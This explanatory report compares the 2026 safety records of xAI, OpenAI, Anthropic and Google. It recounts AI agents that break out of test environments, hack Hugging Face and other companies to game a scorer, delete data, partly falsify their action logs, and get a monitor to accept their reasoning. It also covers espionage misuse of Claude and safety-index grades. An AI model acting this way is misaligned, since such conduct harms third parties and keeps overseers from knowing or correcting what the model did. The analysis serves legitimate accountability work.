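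OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the records. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as coordinator and assigned work to others. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, although their written reasoning showed that they recognised it was outside their task.

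The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automatic scorer would grade their tasks. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They already had the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on.

The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. They succeeded in parts of about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is the most worrying finding, because a company relies on such records to learn what its models have done.

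According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI went public on July 21, ten days after the attack began. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI had also found that its agents had got into a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI paused some of its training and published its own technical report on August 26. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still left some things undisclosed.

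METR acknowledged limits to its inquiry. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. METR also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Even so, the report contains much that OpenAI would probably have preferred to keep quiet.

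Fifteen states quickly demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama issued a subpoena in August. California sued on November 16, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its conduct is a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

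OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and its competitors' disclosures partly support that. But OpenAI had less excuse than most to be surprised, because five months before the break-in the Midas Project had made a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex that concerned safeguards against a misbehaving model.

### Similar failures at Anthropic and Google

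OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Within two days of starting, it found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. In August the company found a fourth case, from January.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
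| Known victims | Hugging Face and Modal Labs | Three organisations in the first three cases, and others in the fourth | Three companies |
| How the models reached the internet | They broke out of a sealed environment | A testing partner's environment was connected by mistake | A testing partner's environment was set up wrongly |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face, in its own case | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Not confirmed |
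| When the public learned | July 21 | July 30, and September for the fourth case | About September 19 |

In Anthropic's most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site that programmers use. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used passwords from one of these systems, which belonged to a security company, to get further into the company's systems. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a real business that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and deleted records.

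Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In July it argued that the incidents were therefore closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and contrasted them with OpenAI's. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgment. Mythos 5 had kept writing that everything was simulated despite strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic admitted that it should not have inferred so much about what the model believed from what it wrote.

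The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mainly blamed poorly controlled testing environments, since the same partner had built all four tests. That explains how the models got access, but not what they did with it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, a lower but still worrying rate.

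Anthropic's response was unusually open. It published the full record of one attack, commissioned an independent inquiry from METR and reported that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning. But Anthropic discovered the incidents only after a competitor's accident prompted it to look, and the January victims went about seven months without hearing from it.

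Google disclosed its incident last. Until then, it had been one of the few laboratories without such a disclosure, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that Gemini had guessed passwords for websites "it thought were part of the test", according to Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, reported that a testing partner's mistake had made this possible. Anthropic had offered much the same explanation in July and withdrawn it in September. Google may be right about Gemini, but after Anthropic's withdrawal, a model's apparent belief that it is in a test needs independent checking.

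None of these accounts describes a similar incident at xAI. Its tests may have been better sealed or its models less persistent, but nobody there may have searched the records as Anthropic did.

### Spies and criminals using Claude

Anthropic's other main problem is deliberate misuse of Claude. In September 2025 the company detected an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group. The group presented its attacks to Claude as legitimate security work and used it against about 30 companies and government agencies, breaching a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence to check its account.

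Anthropic closed the accounts over about ten days, warned the victims and published the case in November. It also banned criminals who, according to the AI Incident Database, had earlier used Claude to extort money from at least 17 organisations. Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and attempts at biological misuse.

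These reports make Claude seem more dangerous than Grok, but they may mostly reflect how hard Anthropic searches for misuse, since a company that doesn't look for spies among its customers will have none to report. OpenAI also publishes regular misuse reports, which the Future of Life Institute counts in its favour.

### Military work

Google and OpenAI once ruled out military uses of their AI. Google reportedly promised this to DeepMind's founders when it bought the company in 2014. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote Google's announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and work with governments on national security. xAI had no such ban, and in February 2026 it reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems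 for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic refused the same terms. It had worked with the military since 2024 but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, and Anthropic lost its contract for refusing. The government also labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. Altman said it contained similar limits. He then conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic, and he strengthened its wording on surveillance.

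Anthropic's costly refusal is probably the clearest case of one of the four companies giving up government business over a stated danger. But its military work has also drawn some of the harshest criticism. Press reports linked Claude to the American campaign against Iran and to a strike on a school in Minab that reportedly killed around 120 children. Asked about it, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. According to the Future of Life Institute, he maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

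A reported link does not establish that Claude had any part in choosing the target, and Amodei's answer may be accurate. But his answer exposes a weakness in Anthropic's limits. An officer makes the final decision whether he approves a machine's list of targets in seconds or checks each one for an hour. A company that cannot see how a classified customer uses its model also cannot tell whether the customer has crossed a red line. OpenAI's limits have the same problem, and xAI has even less to enforce because its terms allow any lawful use.

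### Which cases bear on catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face break-in is the most important incident if incidents are judged by how much more dangerous the same failure would be in a more capable system. Hundreds of agents cooperated without permission, knowingly went beyond their task and tampered with the evidence, much like the deception and loss of control that the leaders have warned about. The agents were pursuing a test score rather than power, and people stopped them within days. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to solve the problem.

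Anthropic's Mythos 5 case also passes the test, even though it involved a single agent and did less damage, because a more capable model that can reason its way to a convenient belief and get its monitor to accept it would be harder to catch. Too little is public about Gemini's reasoning to judge Google's case. The espionage only partly supports the warnings about misuse. Amodei's greatest fear is that AI will make novices capable, but these spies were already skilled and AI made them faster.

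The Grok images fail the test because they are a matter of ordinary product care. They are no less serious for that, since they harmed thousands of people, while the break-ins, as far as anyone knows, physically hurt nobody. The suicides are also mostly a matter of product care, but they have one link to the larger danger. A chatbot that flatters a desperate user because people rated agreeable answers highly, and an agent that attacks a company to pass a test, both learned to satisfy a rough measure of what their developers wanted because training rewarded it.

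Grok's antisemitic posts are somewhere in between. Blocking slurs is routine, but a few lines of new instructions changed a widely used system's behaviour in ways xAI did not foresee. xAI had promised a review to prevent such changes. An error that takes 16 hours to correct in a chatbot could do much more harm in an agent with access to other people's computers.

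## Whether xAI is an outlier

xAI may be the worst of four careless companies rather than the only careless one. Grok's record makes xAI look like an exception, but between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also published safety reports late, weakened their promises and lost control of models that then broke into other companies' systems. If so, pressure on xAI from customers, courts and regulators would leave most of the danger in place, even if it reformed the company.

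The broadest comparison of the four is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

### How the experts grade the companies

The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: these four, Meta, Europe's Mistral, and three from China (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator is whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models, and another is how its models score on a standard safety test. Most of the evidence was already public. The institute also sent each company 35 questions about matters companies seldom disclose, such as how they use a new model internally.

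Seven experts then gave the companies letter grades in each domain they knew about. They graded against a fixed standard and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
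|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 |

Existential safety covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities: its strategy for controlling such systems, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, and its research. The leaders' gravest warnings concern this domain.

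The overall scores are more reliable than the overall letter grades, because the institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table.

### Far from three companies, close to four others

xAI scored 1.36 points below Google DeepMind, the third of the four. Only 0.65 points separate Google DeepMind from Anthropic, so the drop from third place to xAI is about twice the whole spread of the three above it. In this group xAI is plainly the odd one out.

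xAI looks ordinary among all nine companies, and the three highest scorers are the unusual ones. Meta scored 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. The median score is 0.88, which is 0.23 above xAI's and 1.13 below Google DeepMind's.

Reviewers complained that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI, whereas Musk has warned about them since 2014. Yet xAI's and Mistral's scores are only 0.32 points apart, less than a quarter of the gap between xAI and Google DeepMind. If a leader's concern about AI risk reliably made a company more careful, xAI's score should be closer to those of companies whose leaders share Musk's concern.

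Anthropic's lead over xAI also varies greatly by domain. It is widest in governance, at 3.0 grade points (a B against an F), and narrowest in existential safety, at 1.3 (a D+ against an F). These figures are approximate, because an F covers every score below 0.7. Anthropic has a published whistleblowing policy, a named safety officer and long reports, yet it scores only a little over one grade higher than xAI on existential safety, the problem Amodei describes as the gravest.

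Reviewers graded Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the other companies because of their research and their support for outside researchers, but found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three.

### From fourth place to seventh

In the previous edition, from December 2025, xAI received a D and ranked fourth. By July 2026 it had fallen to an F and seventh place, behind Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba.

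The F exaggerates the change. A D- begins at 0.7, so xAI missed it by 0.05. If a domain had four reviewers and one had given xAI a D+ instead of an F, the domain average would have risen by about 0.33 and the overall score by about 0.05, just enough for a D-. The gap between xAI and Google DeepMind is much less sensitive to a single reviewer's grade, since xAI would have to improve by well over one full letter in every domain to close it.

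xAI ranks behind the two Chinese companies because it received an F in the current harms domain, where both of them received a C-. Without that domain, xAI would be roughly level with them or a little ahead. The institute had just added two indicators to the domain, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use. Grok's sexualised images of women and children, which became a craze after the December edition, also now counted, and reviewers cited them. xAI's fall therefore reflects both a real harm and a change in what the institute measured.

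Since the June 3 cut-off, xAI has published a new framework and much fuller model cards, which might raise its grade, although the framework no longer contains numerical thresholds. The cut-off also favoured the top three, because it came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real companies.

### How far to trust the grades

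The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its views affect what it measures. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. This indicator measures agreement with campaigners at least as much as safety practice. A strict institute might well choose strict reviewers, which could help to explain why no company scored above a C+. But strict reviewing would not explain why xAI scored so far below Google DeepMind, which has not won the institute's favour by agreeing with it on policy.

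xAI has a better complaint about the survey. It did not answer this time, though it had answered the previous one, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai all did. Sixteen of the questions concerned whistleblowing, so silence probably hurt xAI most in governance. Suppose that silence explains the whole distance between xAI and Google DeepMind in both governance and information sharing. Correcting for it would add 1.7 points in each domain, and 3.4 points spread over six domains is about 0.57. xAI would then score 1.22, still below Meta and 0.79 below Google DeepMind. Alibaba did not answer the survey either and scored higher than xAI.

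The hardest problem is that the institute's grades depend on what companies disclose, which may not reflect how safe they are. The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies tell it and often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little about them. For example, it does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish the details. A company with strong safety practices that disclosed little about them would get a low grade.

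This matters most for xAI, which publishes least. Its filters against dangerous biology requests did very well in an outside test this autumn, which someone who had read only its framework would not have expected. xAI has also released some of its system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, while Google DeepMind has released none. But the public cannot credit a company for precautions that nobody outside it can see. If xAI has good results, it would lose very little by publishing them.

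Other ratings provide a weaker check than their number suggests. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates companies' published frameworks, but it also gave the institute the indicators and underlying evidence for that domain. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, supplied the institute's list of safety research. Agreement among these ratings therefore comes partly from their use of the same documents. Evaluators working inside all four companies, as METR's now do at Anthropic, would provide a better check.

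### The case for calling xAI an outlier

The strongest evidence against xAI comes from its conduct in two cases, not from anyone's grades. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model exceeded the company's own honesty limit, and it did not mention the limit. OpenAI at least had an argument about the clause at issue with GPT-5.3-Codex. xAI also took about two weeks to restrict Grok from undressing strangers in images, while OpenAI withdrew its over-flattering ChatGPT update within days.

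Reviewers also found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including the absence of data on whether its models can do AI research. They considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody is named to enforce them.

xAI is also unusual in leaving the warnings to Musk. A company's own words matter because its staff can use them. An engineer at Anthropic who wants to delay a launch can quote the company's published policy to her manager. An engineer at xAI has a framework that describes loss of control as speculative, along with a chief executive who has told the staff that what matters is velocity.

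xAI's youth is a partial excuse. It was about two years old when it published its first full framework, roughly the age Anthropic was when it published its own. But Anthropic had to invent the form, and xAI could copy from several competitors. xAI also set out to match the most capable models almost from the start, so it needed the safeguards sooner than a small new company would.

### The case for calling it the extreme of a pattern

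xAI's failings usually have a milder version at one or more of the other three companies. OpenAI and Google have also published safety reports late, it is unclear who could stop a release at Google DeepMind, and all three companies have loosened the kind of pause pledge that xAI never made.

The panel was particularly critical of those retreats. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, a reviewer and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said that companies had backed away from releasing systems only with suitable safeguards and now planned to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim, which was about the industry rather than xAI in particular, is stronger than the written policies support, since all four companies still set conditions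 for release.

Some omissions are nearly universal. No company in the index had run controlled trials on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause harm. In such a trial, one group of volunteers might use the model and another only a search engine, and researchers would compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Almost no company had an independent expert review its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

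Anthropic's score is 1.34 points below an A, almost exactly as far as xAI's is below Google DeepMind's. Someone comparing competitors will notice xAI's gap, but someone who takes the warnings literally will be at least as worried about Anthropic's, because the danger the warnings describe does not become smaller when a company is better than its rivals.

OpenAI and Google have tied some of their safeguards to what competitors do, so a poorly protected release by xAI could give either company grounds to weaken its own safeguards. If it did, xAI would no longer be an outlier.

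xAI is an outlier in a few failures of ordinary diligence. Unlike the other three companies, it released a model that exceeded a published numerical limit without mentioning the limit, and it left a widely abused image tool running for weeks. It has also disclosed the least about how it protects whistleblowers. On the preparations that the leaders' warnings call for, xAI is better described as an extreme case, because the gap between it and the next company is smaller.

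### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic, the company with the highest score, drew the sharpest public attack on any of the four in 2026. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that it warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

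In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety said it was joining a "rare coalition", though it had organised the coalition itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that this odd coalition brought together safety researchers, AI ethicists, supporters of open models and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze signed. By November 24 there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

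Much of the charge is accurate. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of competitors, and its leaked bill was weaker than what Amodei had asked for in public. But the signatories' claim that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published the new policy and its chief science officer defended it in *TIME*. They also left out the state safety laws that Anthropic had supported, in some cases before any competitor did.

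Anthropic has answered such criticism only in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted to start "a race to the top", showing that a careful company can succeed commercially and making safety "something on which AI companies compete". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company had claimed in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The index broadly supports the claim about safeguards. Neither reply deals with the more specific complaints, about the withdrawn pledge and the lobbying.

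The organisers have both friendly and hostile ties to xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has advised xAI on safety, and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin signed the statement. But Devin Kim, who became the center's president, is suing xAI for dismissing him. The signatories also included Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, one of the index's seven reviewers. So several people involved in the ranking that puts Anthropic first also think Anthropic is unsafe.

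Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thought Anthropic could probably manage if AI safety mainly needs careful work by people who care about it, but that the outlook was grim for every company if the problem is harder than that.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went further, telling Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The danger a company poses depends on what its models can do as well as on how carefully it handles them, and the index grades only the second. If Anthropic reaches self-improving AI first, small flaws in its safeguards could matter more than large ones at xAI. But xAI has been close behind the leading models, so its carelessness would not stay harmless for long.

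### Does the loudest warner have the widest gap?

The preamble to *The MisAnthropic Statement* acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are running the same race, but argues that Anthropic differs from them because it alone presents itself as a safety company. On this view, the company with the best conduct may still have the widest gap between words and conduct, because it promises so much more.

The gap between a company's warnings and its precautions is a poor measure of safety, because a company can narrow it by warning less. Suppose, using invented scores out of ten, that Anthropic scores 9 for warnings and 5 for precautions, a gap of 4. Another company scores 3 and 2, a gap of only 1, which it could close by warning a little less. If the real danger is 9 for both companies and their precautions are measured against that instead, Anthropic's gap is still 4, but the other company's is 7.

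xAI would not benefit much from the first method anyway. The company may be quiet, but Musk is not, and few people would score a 10% to 20% chance of AI going bad as a 3.

Even so, the complaint against Anthropic is partly justified. Amodei's warnings have helped the company recruit worried researchers, win trust in Washington and sell to cautious customers. Nolan reported that its share prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that gains from being trusted owes more to the people who trusted it, and they have more reason to complain when it weakens a promise. Anthropic's retreat is therefore a more serious breach of trust than xAI's silence, though that does not make Anthropic the more dangerous company.

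### The two gaps at each company

The table judges each company against the same dangers and against the promises in force when it acted.

| Company | Warning-to-promise gap | Promise-to-conduct gap |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Very wide. Musk expects a substantial chance of disaster, but xAI has never promised to stop training and publishes no test result that would block a release | Wide for a company with so few promises. Its revised framework came 102 days late, it released a model over its own honesty limit, and its promised checks on Grok's instructions failed |
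| OpenAI | Wide. The company calls the risks potentially catastrophic, but may relax its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones | Moderate. It reportedly gave its safety team far less computing power than it had promised, but it later paused training twice when no written promise clearly required it |
| Anthropic | Wide, and wider since February 2026. Amodei's warnings are the most detailed, but the company promises a delay only if it is ahead and the risk is significant | Narrow. It mostly keeps the promises in force, though it narrowed one security standard eight days before a release that had to meet it |
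| Google DeepMind | Wide. Hassabis doubts that anyone can yet be sure of controlling superintelligence, but Google has dropped its reference to putting development on hold | Uncertain. Members of Parliament accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments over a late report, which Google denies, and outsiders can check little else |

The four companies differ less in how far their written promises fall short of their leaders' warnings than in how far their conduct falls short of those promises. None has a written promise that matches its leader's account of the danger. xAI stands out for its conduct because it promised little and still fell short of promises that should have been easy to keep.

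xAI could close much of its distance from the other three without any new science. It could publish its thresholds, name an officer who can hold back a model and release a whistleblowing policy, as Anthropic already does. It would be much harder for Anthropic or OpenAI to improve on a D+ in existential safety, because the reviewers found no company with a credible plan that the others could copy.

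## Why leaders who warn of AI go on building it

None of the four companies has a credible plan for controlling AI far more capable than people, yet all four are trying to build it. Their leaders know this looks contradictory, and each has publicly explained why he continues. Each assumes that somebody else will build such systems if he doesn't.

### The leaders' own reasons

Musk's reasons have changed the most. In 2023, his theory was that a curious, "truth-seeking" AI would be the safest kind. By the launch of Grok 4 in 2025, Hetzner reported, he also wanted to see the outcome for himself, good or bad. In August 2026, he reportedly told the staff of Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX had just bought, that AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About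 AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that it hardly matters who builds it first if nobody can control it.

Musk's position makes sense if he sees building AI as something like parenthood. *'It will inherit your thoughts'* (Hong, 2026) reports that he asked SpaceX employees that same month to think of themselves as Grok's "parents", because the company would train Grok on their work. Parents cannot control a grown child, but they influence what sort of adult it becomes. On this view, it does matter who builds the first uncontrollable AI. But then Grok's character would be the most important safety question at xAI, and the company has not treated it that way. In 2025, a few careless lines of instructions were enough to make Grok praise Hitler.

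Amodei's reasons are partly personal. In his September essay he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He argued that if careful people refused to build AI, the world would lose such medical advances or leave the technology to authoritarian states.

Amodei also thinks that a careful company can make its competitors more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". In November he said that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he said, those companies take an interest in the practice. Anthropic's safety framework came before OpenAI's and Google's, which is some evidence for his view, though all three companies have since loosened theirs.

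Amodei admits that a leading company also "accelerates the field". Suppose the chance of disaster would be 20% if Anthropic did not exist. If the example it sets lowers that chance by three percentage points and the acceleration it causes raises it by two, the chance is 19% and Anthropic has helped. If the acceleration adds four points instead, the chance is 21% and Anthropic has made things worse. Nobody has measured either effect, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work will turn out well.

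Altman's case for continuing to build AI relies on gradual release. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that releasing weaker systems first gives people time to adapt and avoids having only "one shot to get it right". In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman called this approach one of the company's best decisions. In *Our principles* (2026), he added that wide access stops a few companies from holding all the power. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further.

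He traces the policy to GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI was nervous about releasing, and now calls that worry misplaced. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees. He says OpenAI was already taking the gradual approach when it released GPT-2 in stages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

Gradual release works best for harms that people can see and recover from. It offers little protection against a model that causes harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. Altman accepts that gradual release cannot be the company's only safety strategy.

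Hassabis builds AI for the sake of science. He says in a published conversation that he has always had "a deep desire to better understand the world" (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that the technical risks are solvable if people have enough time, but that the present race does not allow it. He proposes an American standards body that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies, and he hopes it would lead to shared international standards.

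But a love of science does not explain why Google is racing to build general systems, since narrower ones can also advance science. AlphaFold, for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize, predicts the shapes of proteins and could not turn against people. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, he said at Davos in January that the industry puts too little effort into such projects. He would presumably answer that general AI could do for every science what AlphaFold did for one.

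### A race that neither company wants

In July, Axios described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides would both gain by cooperating but each does better for itself by refusing.

Suppose two companies, Cedar and Maple, compete for a market worth 10 points. At equal speed they get 5 each. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each company also loses 1 point for the danger of a disaster if both slow down, 4 if one races and 6 if both race.

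| | Maple slows down | Maple races |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar slows down | Cedar 4, Maple 4 | Cedar −3, Maple 5 |
| Cedar races | Cedar 5, Maple −3 | Cedar −1, Maple −1 |

If Maple slows down, Cedar gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down. If Maple races, Cedar gets −1 by racing and −3 by slowing down. Cedar therefore races either way, and so does Maple. Each ends up with −1, when each could have had 4 if both had slowed down.

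Hassabis said in January that a slowdown by one company, or even by the whole West, is "no use unless the whole world agrees" (quoted in New Savanna, 2026). This seems too strong, because in the table the danger falls from 6 to 4 if Cedar slows down alone. That helps everyone, but Cedar bears the loss from slowing down.

The result also depends on how much the companies fear a disaster. If Cedar's managers put the danger of racing alone at 6 points, because they expect a disaster to kill them along with everyone else, racing while Maple goes slowly would bring them only 3. They would then prefer to slow down if Maple did too. A leader who means his warnings of extinction literally should therefore be eager for a deal he can trust. He might still race if he thought his company was much safer than its competitors, which is roughly what Amodei believes about Anthropic.

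Suppose that inspectors work inside both companies and report any secret acceleration within weeks, so the other company speeds up too. The cheat keeps only a small lead, worth 6 points of the market against 4, and both companies bear the full danger of a race.

| | Maple slows down | Maple races |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar slows down | Cedar 4, Maple 4 | Cedar −2, Maple 0 |
| Cedar races | Cedar 0, Maple −2 | Cedar −1, Maple −1 |

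A company that cheats now gets 0 instead of 4, so a joint slowdown is stable once it begins. Racing is stable too, because if Cedar is sure Maple will race, it gets −1 by racing and −2 by slowing down. The companies therefore need some trust to start a slowdown, but not much. With these numbers, Cedar does better on average by slowing down if it thinks the chance that Maple will too is more than one in five.

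For any long slowdown, the evidence fits the first table better. Hassabis told Axios in July that the other leaders broadly agreed with his plan for a standards body (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026), so there is some trust. But only Anthropic is known to have given outside evaluators employee-like access, so the companies cannot yet check on one another. Karpf also doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. He argues that someone who sits beside Anthropic's staff and does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there.

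Competition with China makes a deal harder still. When the interviewer at Davos told Amodei that he could just slow down, he replied that America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. Without them, he said, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident the two could work it out. Both men have since endorsed a slower pace, but no agreement between their companies on how fast to go had become public by early December.

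The first table is wrong about short slowdowns, however. It implies that no company would slow down alone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both did. Amodei argued in September that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, ABC News reported. "Pacing the Frontier", which was signed by employees, said that no company could ease off alone. That may be true of a slowdown lasting years, but a company can evidently slow down alone for weeks.

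### Marketing, money and fatalism

Competition is only one possible explanation. Each of the others predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Competition | Companies race even when they have plenty of money, and slow down more readily if others do |
| Warnings as marketing | Leaders warn more loudly when they have something to sell, and sacrifice nothing for safety |
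| Investor pressure | Companies that need outside money take more risks than those that do not |
| A different idea of safety | A leader neglects the usual precautions but works hard on his own kind |
| Fatalism | A leader makes little effort on any precaution or law |

Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department: "It is called 'existential risk.'" He pointed out that within about a week in September, a researcher resigned with a dire warning, the company published a report on misuse of Claude, and Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Quartz had already read Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement".

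Amodei's account partly supports the charge, because the race to the top depends on recruits and customers being drawn to a company with a reputation for care. But a company can believe what it advertises. Karpf notes that Anthropic has talked of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Only AI that could do a large share of the world's work could earn that much, and such AI would also be powerful enough to be dangerous, so the sales pitch and the warning both depend on the forecast that AI will become that capable.

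Marketing does not explain the timing of the other leaders' warnings well. Musk and Altman gave their gravest warnings before they had any AI to sell. Altman then became more cheerful while OpenAI was raising ever larger sums, though a marketing strategy would have required him to sound more alarmed. Hassabis has kept to much the same message since 2023 and has had no share offering of his own to promote. Marketing may help to explain why Anthropic warns so often and so prominently, but it does not explain why the warnings began.

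The evidence for investor pressure is stronger, and some of it comes from OpenAI. The company wrote in 2023 that it had capped its shareholders' returns so that it would not be tempted to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophic. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

Altman's decision to keep OpenAI private in 2026 looks like resistance to that pressure, but OpenAI might well have waited anyway. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, cited a June *New York Times* report that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay. A top consideration at the time was SpaceX's offering, after which SpaceX's shares jumped and then quickly fell. Safety may still have been a real reason by September.

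The need for investors' money explains much less at Google, which is also racing to build AI but has a large advertising business to help pay for it. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*, Hassabis says, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will." He is describing a fear of competitors, which Google would still have if it never needed to raise money again.

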